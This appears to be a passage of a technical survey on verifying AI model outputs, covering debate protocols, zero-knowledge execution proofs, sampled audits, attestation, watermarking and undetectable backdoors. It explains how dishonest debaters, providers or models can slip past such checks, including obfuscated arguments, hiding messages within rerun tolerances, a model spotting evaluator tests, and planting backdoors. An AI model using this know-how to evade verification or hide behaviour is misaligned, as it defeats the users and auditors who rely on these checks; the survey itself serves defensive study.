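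Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks satisfy their assumption, and they haven't tested the protocols in practice. Their model also assumes that the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it. They describe the case where people don't know how to do the task at all as an open problem.

### Debate between two models

The contract could be easier to check with two competing producers. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. One model defends the contract as sound, the other points to a passage as bad, and the judge has to read only that passage. Debate also works for every problem in PSPACE, and this result, unlike Shamir's theorem, still holds when the computation consults an oracle. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras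 later showed that, under suitable assumptions, debaters with limited computing power can settle the result of any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of questions to the judge.

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. That depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true. One known difficulty is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false, so that its opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it.

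Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version, the opponent estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The first debater then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. But the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the opponent's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on how the first debater cheats.

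*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations. One model, the defender, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the critic, can either pick a subclaim to examine further or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the defender loses. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does.

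Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and the defender says 66 support the claim. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim, meaning a paper the defender was wrong about. If each subclaim splits into 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom after three levels. The critic's chance of reaching a false one is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, so about 190 runs give the critic a 95% chance of success.

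This answers part of the criticism, because the critic needs no special skill at finding flaws. The sampling is simple enough that a verifier might not need a second model to do it, which would make the scheme similar to Chen and colleagues' spot checks. Li and colleagues point out that, at a single step, robustness is the special case of their condition in which the critic is equally likely to pick any subclaim. Neither approach fully contains the other, since Chen and colleagues fix the whole computation in advance, while the defender in a debate can choose how to break up each claim as it goes.

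There is less evidence that debate helps in practice. Hammond and Adam-Day cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which judges did better with two debating models than with one model that advised them, but gained relatively little over judging alone. Kenton and colleagues didn't train the models to debate.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it treats human judgment purely as an oracle. Sensitive arguments therefore still take a lot of work to check, even when they are right. The claim is true if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support it, but a defender who relies on that count loses the debate.

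## Proving that a stated model produced the output

A language model's reply is calculated from its weights, the prompt and some random numbers by a fixed procedure. This procedure requires no human judgment, which would be hard to fit into an interactive proof. A producer can therefore supply an *execution proof*, which is evidence that a stated model, run on a stated input, gave a stated output.

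Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons to want proof that a stated model produced an output. A routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with a reply on its way to the user. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) adds that if developers or countries ever agreed to slow down, they would want credible evidence that the others had limited high-risk work.

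A user who had the weights and enough hardware could check an output by running the model again. When the weights are secret, the producer can publish a commitment to them once, and then send each reply with a proof that the committed model produced it.

### From a model to a short proof

The usual tool is a SNARK, short for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". It is succinct because checking takes far less work than repeating the computation, and non-interactive because the producer sends a single message. "Argument" means the soundness is computational. "Of knowledge" means a producer can succeed only if it has weights that match the commitment.

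*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) builds such a system for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. The first step is to convert the model's calculations to exact whole-number arithmetic. A proof needs every step to have one right answer, but models normally calculate with rounded fractions, and the rounding can vary from run to run. In Sable's version of Qwen, the weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and lookup tables replace functions such as exponentials.

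The proof treats these numbers as remainders modulo a prime, which creates a new way to cheat. Suppose one neuron multiplies the inputs 5 and 4 by the weights 3 and −2 and adds the results to get 15 − 8 = 7. Modulo 101, 108 is the same as 7, so a producer could write 108 instead and the equation would still hold. The proof must also show that every number stays in a range too small to wrap around. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and the sums in the model's linear layers stay below about 540 million.

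Next, the producer commits to every intermediate number in the run. Sable has more than 80 billion of these numbers for a text of 4,096 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The producer hashes the data in blocks, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing to form a Merkle tree. The few hashes near the top are the commitment. To reveal one block later, the producer sends it with the neighboring hashes on its path up the tree, and the verifier uses them to recompute the committed hash.

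A spot check of the raw data would probably miss a single false number, so the producer first encodes the data with a Reed–Solomon code. The producer treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at twice as many points. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than half of those points, so changing even one number changes more than half of the encoded list. A moderate number of random checks will almost certainly expose the difference.

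The producer then has to show that the committed numbers follow from one another. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the sum-check protocol applies. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes the standard way to chain these checks, called GKR after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, whose doubly-efficient proofs introduced it. The verifier starts with a claim about the output layer, and each sum-check reduces the claim to one about the previous layer, until it reaches the input, which the verifier knows. The verifier doesn't have the weights, so it can't evaluate the formula itself as it did in the earlier sum-check example. Instead, the producer opens its commitment to the weights at a random point. The producer uses a separate argument to prove that every value the model looked up is in the table.

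### Replacing the verifier's coins

So far, the producer has needed a live verifier to send random challenges. The producer can instead compute each challenge by hashing the statement and all its own earlier messages, as in Kaltofen's determinant protocol. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced this method in 1986. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the whole exchange, so a single proof can convince any number of people.

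The hash has to cover every message. If it left one out, the producer could see the challenge first and then choose that message to fit it.

The producer also gains the chance to retry. In a live conversation, it gets one attempt at a false claim before the verifier rejects it. Working alone, it can alter a message slightly and hash again until it gets a challenge that suits it. The small sum-check example had a soundness error of just under 2%, so a cheat would need only about 50 attempts. Real systems must have a far smaller error. Solberg puts Sable's at 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so a producer that computed 2⁶⁰ hashes, about a quintillion, would still have less than one chance in eight trillion. This calculation assumes that the hash is a perfectly random function, but researchers have broken some proof systems that use hashes to generate challenges.

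### What zero knowledge adds

Sound proofs can still reveal a model's weights. Each Sable proof reveals data from 153 random places in every column of encoded weights. Solberg calculates that a client who kept about 19,000 proofs could recover every weight by linear algebra. This does no harm with Qwen, whose weights are public, but it would let clients copy a secret model served the same way.

A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. To show that a protocol has this property, cryptographers describe a program that doesn't have the weights but can choose the challenges in advance. If this program can produce transcripts that look just like real ones, then the real ones can't contain any usable information about the weights.

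Producers do this by mixing in random numbers. In sum-check, for example, the producer first commits to a random polynomial, and the verifier then picks a random multiplier. The producer proves the sum of the real polynomial plus that multiple of the random one. Its messages look random, but the verifier can still check the total.

Secret weights also make the commitment harder to interpret. With an open model, anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the provider's. With a secret model, the proof shows only that the same committed weights produced each reply, so a provider that committed to a cheap model from the start could still give a valid proof for every reply. An evaluator would have to demand proofs during its tests so that users could check that their replies carry the same commitment as the tested model.

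### The trapdoor in a trusted setup

Some SNARKs use a commitment called KZG, after Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg, because it keeps proofs very short. It requires a *trusted setup*, in which someone picks a random secret number s, publishes disguised versions of s, s², s³ and so on, and then destroys s. Anyone can use the published values to compute a disguised version of f(s) for any polynomial f up to a certain size, and this is the commitment to f.

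To prove that f(3) = v, the producer divides f(X) − v by X − 3 to get a polynomial q(X), and sends a disguised q(s). The division works out exactly only if f(3) really is v. The verifier can test one equation on the disguised values:

f(s) − v = q(s) × (s − 3)

Suppose s is 7 and f(X) is X² + 1. The true value of f(3) is 10, and q(X) is X + 3. The left side is 50 − 10 = 40 and the right side is 10 × 4 = 40, so the verifier accepts.

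Someone who kept s could just as easily "prove" that f(3) is 14. The left side would then be 50 − 14 = 36. The forger divides 36 by s − 3, which is 4, and sends a disguised 9. The equation holds, and the verifier can't tell that the 9 didn't come from a polynomial. Without s, the forger wouldn't know what to divide by.

The number s is thus a trapdoor. Its holder can prove that a model gave a reply it never gave, and the forged proof passes the same check as a genuine one. The usual precaution is to have many people build s together, each adding a secret of their own. Nobody knows s as long as at least one of them destroys their secret. The producer shouldn't run the setup alone. The experiments in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) with GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-2-70B used KZG with locally generated test parameters. That is reasonable for measuring speed, but users couldn't rely on proofs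 from a provider that did the same.

Other systems avoid the trapdoor. Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve commit with hash functions and Reed–Solomon codes, which have no secret parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) also describes a method that hides the weights without a trusted setup. Proofs that use hash-based commitments tend to be longer.

### What full proofs cost

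In 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in about 15 minutes. Two systems published in November 2026 handle larger models in less time, each on a single graphics processor.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | 803 s | under 200 kB | yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 texts of 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per text | yes |
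| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | no |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | no |

FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. To compare the systems, Solberg divides proving time by the number of parameters used and the number of tokens. By that measure, zkLLM's proofs take 40 to 64 times as long as Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B, although newer hardware accounts for part of the difference. FlashProve is in the same range as Sable and also hides the weights, but only for shorter texts.

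Proving is still much slower than running the model. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much processor time as serving the same model with vLLM, a common serving program. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own program for running the integer model, and about 90 times as long as a faster, conventional program. That comes to 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public rental prices. Checking a proof on ordinary processors takes 17 to 21 seconds with FlashProve and about 19 seconds with Sable.

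FlashProve also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights. Because this commitment has to keep the weights hidden, it can support proofs for only about 16 million requests.

The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the one the model rates most likely after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. This mode doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including the point where it stops. When the model picks tokens at random, the random numbers depend on a value that the client supplies, so the provider can't keep drawing until it gets a reply it likes. But it could refuse to answer until the client sends a value that produces one, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

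A proof covers only the integer version of the model, so the provider has to serve that version. Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, it scored 81.8% to the original's 83.2%, and on grade-school math problems it scored 88.0% to the original's 88.6%. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These losses are modest, but test results for the original model don't apply exactly to the version in the proof.

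Relying on a proof also means trusting the software. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and they supply a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one in C++. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, according to Pogorelec, and nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the model's weights.

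Some published timings in this field rest on less evidence than they appear to. *NanoZK* (2026) gives a time of about two minutes for GPT-2 on 12 machines, which it labels a projection from tests on much smaller networks. The Llama-2-70B result in *Seal, Then Sample* comes from one run.

### Checking a random path

Few providers would spend 90 times as much on proving a reply as on generating it. In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues proposed a check that needs much less computation. Proving takes milliseconds because the producer only commits to its work and reveals small parts of it.

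A neural network computes each neuron's value, or activation, from the activations that feed into it. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function φ to the total:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

The check works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights in advance.
2. It runs the model on the user's query, sends the output, and commits to every activation.
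3. The verifier picks one output neuron at random. The producer reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it, and the weights between them. The verifier checks the equation.
4. The verifier picks one of those incoming neurons at random and repeats the check, continuing back until it reaches the input.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking neurons at random from the whole network. But when they compared different models, the discrepancies typically showed up only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path crosses every layer and ends at the input, which the producer can't change.

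The method was tested on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and on the language model Llama-2-7B. In these tests, the check always detected when a server ran a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. Attempts to forge activations, for example by searching for values that would lead to a chosen output, all failed, as did attempts to swap the scores of possible outputs.

Anchuri and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee than a SNARK's. Their *other-model soundness* means the check catches a server that runs a different model, provided that its outputs are far enough from the right ones. This guarantee depends on measured statistical properties of the models. A slightly compressed copy of the promised model, which a provider might well use to save money, may be too similar for the guarantee to cover. *Full soundness* would cover any server behavior. It follows for classifiers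 with two possible answers, because the server can only swap one for the other, but Anchuri and colleagues leave it as an open problem for language models.

Checking random paths can easily miss a small change. Suppose a producer runs the right model, changes one activation in a layer of 4,096 neurons, and computes everything after that correctly. Only the altered neuron's equation fails. A random path has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron, so 1,000 paths would miss it 78% of the time. The producer might not be able to get the output it wants by changing a single activation, but the check does little to deter it from trying.

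Using a hash to choose the path is unsafe, because a dishonest producer could retry in private and would soon get a path that avoids the part it falsified. Sampled checks therefore need a live verifier or a public source of random numbers.

The method also doesn't hide the weights, since the producer reveals some of them at every check. Anchuri and colleagues have another protocol that works for any kind of cheating, provided two providers run the same query and at least one is honest. When the outputs differ, the client asks both providers for their state halfway through the computation. If the states match, the dispute lies in the second half; if not, it lies in the first. The client keeps halving the disputed part and soon reaches a single step, which it can check itself.

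### Why honest reruns differ

A verifier that has the weights can rerun the model, but even an honest rerun may give a different reply. Computers round to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add them in different orders, depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together.

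These tiny differences can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. After that, the replies can diverge completely, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial models give varying replies even at temperature zero, where they should always pick the highest-scoring token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software give different replies on different graphics processors.

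The verifier can avoid the divergence by feeding the producer's reply into the model instead of generating its own. At each position, it compares its numbers with the producer's and accepts small differences. To set the tolerance, it runs the stated model on many kinds of hardware, measures how much the results vary, and chooses a limit that runs of that model rarely exceed.

TOPLOC, a method developed by Jack Min Ong and colleagues in 2025, checks whether the stated model produced an output. The provider sends only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, encoding the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Ong and colleagues reported no false alarms and no missed substitutions in their tests, but the true error rates could still be above zero. For example, a method that makes no errors in 1,000 tests could have a true error rate as high as about 0.3%.

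Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced DiFR later that year. It can work from the reply alone if both sides use the same random numbers. The verifier measures how far each of the provider's tokens was from the one it would have picked. With 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished an honest model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight with an AUROC above 0.999. A version that also compares activations did as well with two tokens.

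Even a test with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 false accusations a day against a service that answers a million queries a day. As with SVIP, it is safer to judge a provider on many replies together.

A dishonest producer can do anything that stays within the limit, whatever the limit is. If one token in a hundred is close to a tie, a reply of 1,000 tokens has about ten such choices, and a producer that can pick either side each time has about 1,000 acceptable replies, enough to hide a short message. Roy Rinberg and colleagues studied this risk in 2025 because an attacker on a company's server could use such choices to smuggle out the model's weights. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, their test cut the amount an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, which would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. An exact proof of an integer model does not allow the producer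 any of these choices.

### Auditing a sample of replies

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, combine proofs with a tolerance, and save money by proving only a few replies. Their scheme is for commercial models with secret weights:

1. An auditor sends queries that look like any other user's. For every reply, the provider commits to the scores that the model gave to the possible next tokens.
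2. The auditor then asks for proofs for its own queries.
3. The provider proves how far its scores were from those of an ideal, full-precision version of the model that follows the same tokens.
4. The auditor collects these distances over many queries. Ordinary rounding gives a stable pattern of small distances, a different model gives larger ones, and lower precision spreads them out.

Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of replies and each check of a dishonest reply has a 1% chance of exposing it. Auditing about 3,000 queries would then catch the provider with 95% probability. That is very little work for a service that answers billions of queries, and Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1%. The scheme can also detect a provider that bills for hidden reasoning tokens the model never produced.

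Like planted questions, the audits don't protect against a rare lie. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider wants to save or make money, cheats on at least 10% of queries, and can't recognize the auditor. They exclude attacks that cost the provider more than honest service would.

VeriLLM checks outputs by rerunning the model instead of using proofs. A model normally generates one token at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. A verifier that already has the reply can process all the tokens in parallel, which Wang and colleagues say takes about 1% as much computation as generating them. Other computers in the network rerun the model and submit some of its internal values. Each must commit to its values before seeing anyone else's. If someone disputes the verdict, a new random group repeats the check.

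VeriLLM suits open models because every verifier needs the weights. It also assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest. A SNARK doesn't need that assumption, since anyone can check the proof on their own.

| Method | Who needs the weights | Cost | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Provider | 72 to 94 times the cost of serving | Shortened replies |
| Random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | Provider | Milliseconds per query | Similar models and small, targeted changes |
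| Random audits (Guo and colleagues) | Provider | About 1% of serving capacity | Cheating on a few replies |
| Rerun by a network (Wang and colleagues) | Provider and verifiers | About 1% of the cost of the reply | Changes within the tolerance |

Any scheme that checks samples of the work has to tie that work to the reported answer. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a program that adds up a list of prime numbers. The producer supplies a compact record of the primes it found, and the verifier recomputes a few and checks that they appear in the record. This catches a producer that skipped some of the work. But a producer that found every prime and then reported a false total would pass, so the verifier also has to repeat the whole calculation some of the time. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies similar random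 replays to model training.

### Valid proofs of wrong answers

A valid execution proof, like a valid signature, can accompany a false answer. If a model outputs "33 is prime", the proof shows only that the committed weights, applied to the prompt, produced that output. A model that deceives its users would also pass the check, because its weights did produce the deceptive reply.

The prompt can also cause problems, because providers often put their own instructions before the user's question. Solberg points out that a proof about a text with a hidden beginning proves a different statement, so the client has to see everything the model read. A provider that wants to keep its instructions secret can't use Sable in this way.

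An execution proof lets a user apply what others have learned about a model. If evaluators found that the committed model answers 97% of a certain kind of question correctly, a user who asks that kind of question knows that the figure applies to the model that replied, because the proof rules out a cheaper substitute. But the proof is equally valid for the 3% of answers that are wrong, and the 97% may be too high if the model detected that the evaluators' questions were a test.

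## When the producer holds the secret

Proving that a model produced a reply can take about 90 times as much computation as generating the reply. Signing the reply takes almost none. As in RSA, the producer signs with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Signing takes so much less computation because it establishes only that the holder of the private key signed the reply, not that the model produced it.

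### Signed outputs

*Backdoors in ML Models*, Choi and Wu's (2026) notes on an MIT lecture, calls a signature scheme secure if someone who has seen many signed messages still can't sign a new one. In 1988, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues developed the first scheme with a rigorous proof of security, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*.

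An AI company that signs its replies should sign the whole prompt and reply, along with the time and the name of the model. Suppose a user asks whether two drugs are safe to take together and the model answers "Yes". If the company signs only that word, anyone can attach the signed "Yes" to a different question. Signing the full exchange also lets the user show a court exactly what the company's system told them.

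The signature doesn't prove which model produced the output. A company that secretly runs a cheaper model can sign a statement naming the expensive one, and the signature will verify. The signature helps only if someone later uncovers the substitution, because the company then can't deny having made the claim. Users also have to trust that the company has kept its key safe and that the public key they hold is really the company's.

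### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation puts the key in a chip, so that the company running the model doesn't control it:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software that it loads. That software can hash the model's weights in turn.
3. The user sends a random number. The chip signs the hashes together with this number, so the company can't replay an old answer.
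4. The user checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the hashes with those of software and weights that the user is willing to accept.

The software can also create its own signing key inside the protected part of the chip and use it to sign every reply. The user then has a chain of signatures from the manufacturer to the reply. The chain supports nearly the same claim as an execution proof, but the model runs at close to its usual speed and needs no conversion to whole numbers.

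The user has to trust more people in exchange. A dishonest manufacturer could certify a fake chip. A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of bugs, so someone has to have read the program. The chip must also keep its key secret from the server's owner, who in this case is the producer. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail. A device that cost less than $1,000 and sat between the processor and its memory let them recover the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An operator with such a key can sign any hash. Intel treats such physical attacks as outside what its chips protect against, but the operator of an AI system has physical access to its own machines.

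Even an unbroken chain of signatures tells the user nothing about the drugs. If the attested model wrongly answers "Yes", every signature still verifies.

### A watermark in the choice of words

Anyone who copies a signed text can leave the signature behind. A watermark avoids this by putting the evidence in the words themselves. Aaronson designed one at OpenAI shortly before the company released ChatGPT.

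A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program running it normally picks one at random. Aaronson's scheme instead makes this choice using numbers from a keyed pseudorandom function. Anyone with the key can recompute these numbers, which look random to everyone else.

1. The model gives each candidate token i a probability pᵢ.
2. The function takes the key, the last few tokens and the candidate, and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1.
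3. The program picks the candidate with the largest value of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).
4. To test a text later, the key holder computes r again for each token that appears in it and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)).

Suppose the model has two candidates for the next word:

| Candidate | Probability p | Number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| big | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

The program writes "big". In the test, this word adds ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, to the score.

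It may seem that the rule must distort the text, since it chose the less likely word. But over many contexts it chooses "big" exactly 20% of the time. If rᵢ is random, then rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is below a given value t with probability t^(pᵢ), and the values for all the other candidates are below t with probability t^(1−pᵢ). The chance that candidate i wins is therefore

∫₀¹ t^(1−pᵢ) · pᵢ t^(pᵢ−1) dt = pᵢ

Aaronson says that people found this the most counterintuitive part. The scheme never changes the model's probabilities, only how the program uses them.

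In a text written without the key, each r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average score is 1 per token. The watermark favors tokens with r close to 1, which raises the average. When the model chooses among n equally likely candidates, the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 1.5 for two candidates and about 2.9 for ten. If every token in a 100-token text were a choice between two equally likely candidates, the expected score would be 150. Unmarked text would average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so the gap is five standard deviations. The key holder doesn't need the prompt or the model to run this test.

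With only one candidate token, the formula gives 1, the same as for unmarked text, so the watermark needs entropy, meaning uncertainty about which token comes next. If one token in ten offers an even choice between two words and the rest are certain, the average is 1.05, and a gap of five standard deviations takes 10,000 tokens instead of 100. A question with a single short answer leaves no room for a watermark, but such answers are often the easiest to check directly, so the verifier has less need of one.

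Translating the text removes the watermark. Aaronson's example is a student who asks ChatGPT for a term paper in French and puts it through Google Translate. The translation program chooses the English words without the key, so their values of r are ordinary random numbers and the average score falls back to 1. Light editing does less damage. If the function uses the previous four tokens, replacing one token spoils only that token's score and the next four. Aaronson would like a watermark in the underlying ideas, which could survive translation, but he doesn't yet know how to define one precisely. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and others are working on the problem.

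This scheme also lacks the main advantage of RSA, because the same key both makes and detects the mark. Someone who obtained the key to check texts could also write marked texts and attribute them to the company. The radar that inspired Diffie had the same weakness. So the company has to keep the detector to itself, and everyone else has to trust its results.

### SynthID in 2026

OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's method, partly because it worried that customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind uses a method in Gemini that Aaronson calls extremely similar. It is part of SynthID, which *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text.

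In early October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced it as a way to identify content made with AI tools from Google or its partners. It detects marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple is coming soon. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, the site accepts 20 file formats for images, video and audio. It accepts none for text, so it doesn't help Aaronson's colleagues, who have been asking for a way to tell whether students used AI.

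A positive result means that an AI model with SynthID probably generated or edited the file, so a real photograph with a small AI retouch could also test positive. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the file may come from a model without SynthID, or heavy editing may have weakened the mark.

Rijo found no published accuracy figures for the site. DeepMind researchers reported in October 2025 that a version of the image watermark for outside partners detected 99.72% of marked images after worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Its false-alarm rate was 0.1%. Google says people make a million SynthID checks a day. If the same false-alarm rate applied and none of those files carried a mark, about 1,000 a day would test positive.

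Google also forbids automated bulk checks. Without a limit like this, a forger could alter a file slightly, test it, and repeat until the mark disappeared.

### Undetectable backdoors

A dishonest producer can use a secret to control a model as well as to identify its output. A *backdoor* is a hidden change that lets whoever holds a key alter a model's behavior on chosen inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

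They proved two main theorems. The first applies to any classifier when the auditor can query the model but can't see inside it. Without the key, the auditor can't feasibly find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original, so testing won't expose the backdoor. Even someone who has seen many doctored inputs can't make a new one. The theorem assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, because finding such an input would amount to forging a signature. Choi and Wu point out that an auditor who can read the weights may still find the backdoor.

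The second theorem covers an auditor who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. It applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer, and it needs more specialized assumptions. One version assumes that a continuous form of the learning with errors problem is hard to solve, and the other assumes that certain faint patterns in random data are hard to detect. The company can use the bank's data and follow the agreed training method exactly, cheating only in how it draws the "random" numbers.

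These theorems also limit what anyone can certify. Suppose a training method always produces robust models, meaning no small change to an input can reverse their decisions. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, there is another model that no efficient test can distinguish from the first, but in which a small change to the input can reverse any decision.

Execution proofs don't help here, since the approval of a doctored loan application is a genuine output of the committed weights. A proof that the company trained the model honestly could help, if the bank supplies the random numbers or both sides generate them together. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a proof takes far more work than the training itself. It also suits a company that only rents out computing power better than one hired for its expertise. In *Backdoors in ML*, their notes on a later lecture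 in the same course, Alam and Saalmann (2026) add that cryptography can't stop a company from training honestly on false data.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter outside the model can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones.

### Flaws in the 2022 result and a stronger one

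Aaronson reports that Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa found technical problems with the 2022 paper, and thinks further work is needed to clarify the situation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa explain one of the problems in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). For networks whose details are public, Goldwasser and colleagues hadn't analyzed whether someone without the key could do what the key holder does. In the version that relies on learning with errors, someone without the key can efficiently find more damaging changes to the input than the key provides. The key therefore gives its holder no real advantage, though this objection doesn't make the backdoor detectable.

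In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result that does guarantee an advantage. Their key works differently from the bank's. Adding it to any input changes the input substantially but leaves the output almost the same, so a system that compares images could treat two different pictures as a match. The theorem applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change, and it compresses n input values into m.
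- The remaining layers never magnify or shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

For such networks, the backdoor is statistically hidden, meaning that even an auditor with unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing when telling a backdoored model from an honest one. This advantage shrinks roughly like √(m/n). The auditor could find a key by trying every possibility, but this wouldn't prove that the model was backdoored, because honestly trained networks also contain such keys, though nobody knows them. The key holder's exclusive use of the backdoor is only computationally secure, because it depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) being hard. If they are, no efficient method can find, without the key, any pair of inputs that matches nearly as closely.

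The guarantee is weak for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the idea on 784-pixel images of clothing, which the first layer reduced to 256 numbers. For those sizes, √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the bound hardly limits the auditor. Reducing it to 0.01 would require an input about 10,000 times as long as the first layer's output, even ignoring the theorem's constant and logarithmic factors. In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted key produced an output of less than one billionth, while the best of three ordinary search methods got no lower than 0.03. But the theorem doesn't cover backdoors that strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could detect them, but leave the question open.

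| Result | Models covered | What the auditor may have | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any classifier | Answers to queries | Secure signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Weights, data and random numbers | Specific problems about random data are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Weights and unlimited computing power | Lattice problems are hard, so that only the key holder can use the backdoor |

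### Using a backdoor to prove who trained a model

An honest trainer can use the same kind of key to show that a model is its own. It publishes the model and keeps the key secret. If someone disputes who trained the model, the trainer reveals the key, and anyone can run the model on two inputs, one all zeros and the other the key. If the outputs nearly match, the claim is accepted. The real trainer always passes this test, and anyone else has a negligible chance of passing unless they can solve the lattice problem.

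This is close to Diffie's original idea, because the verifier can judge an answer it couldn't have found. Revealing the key works only once, since anyone who sees it can reuse it, but Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the trainer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that it has the key. The key shows only who drew the random numbers in the first layer, so another company could have trained the rest of the network. Ordinary language models also don't meet the three conditions.

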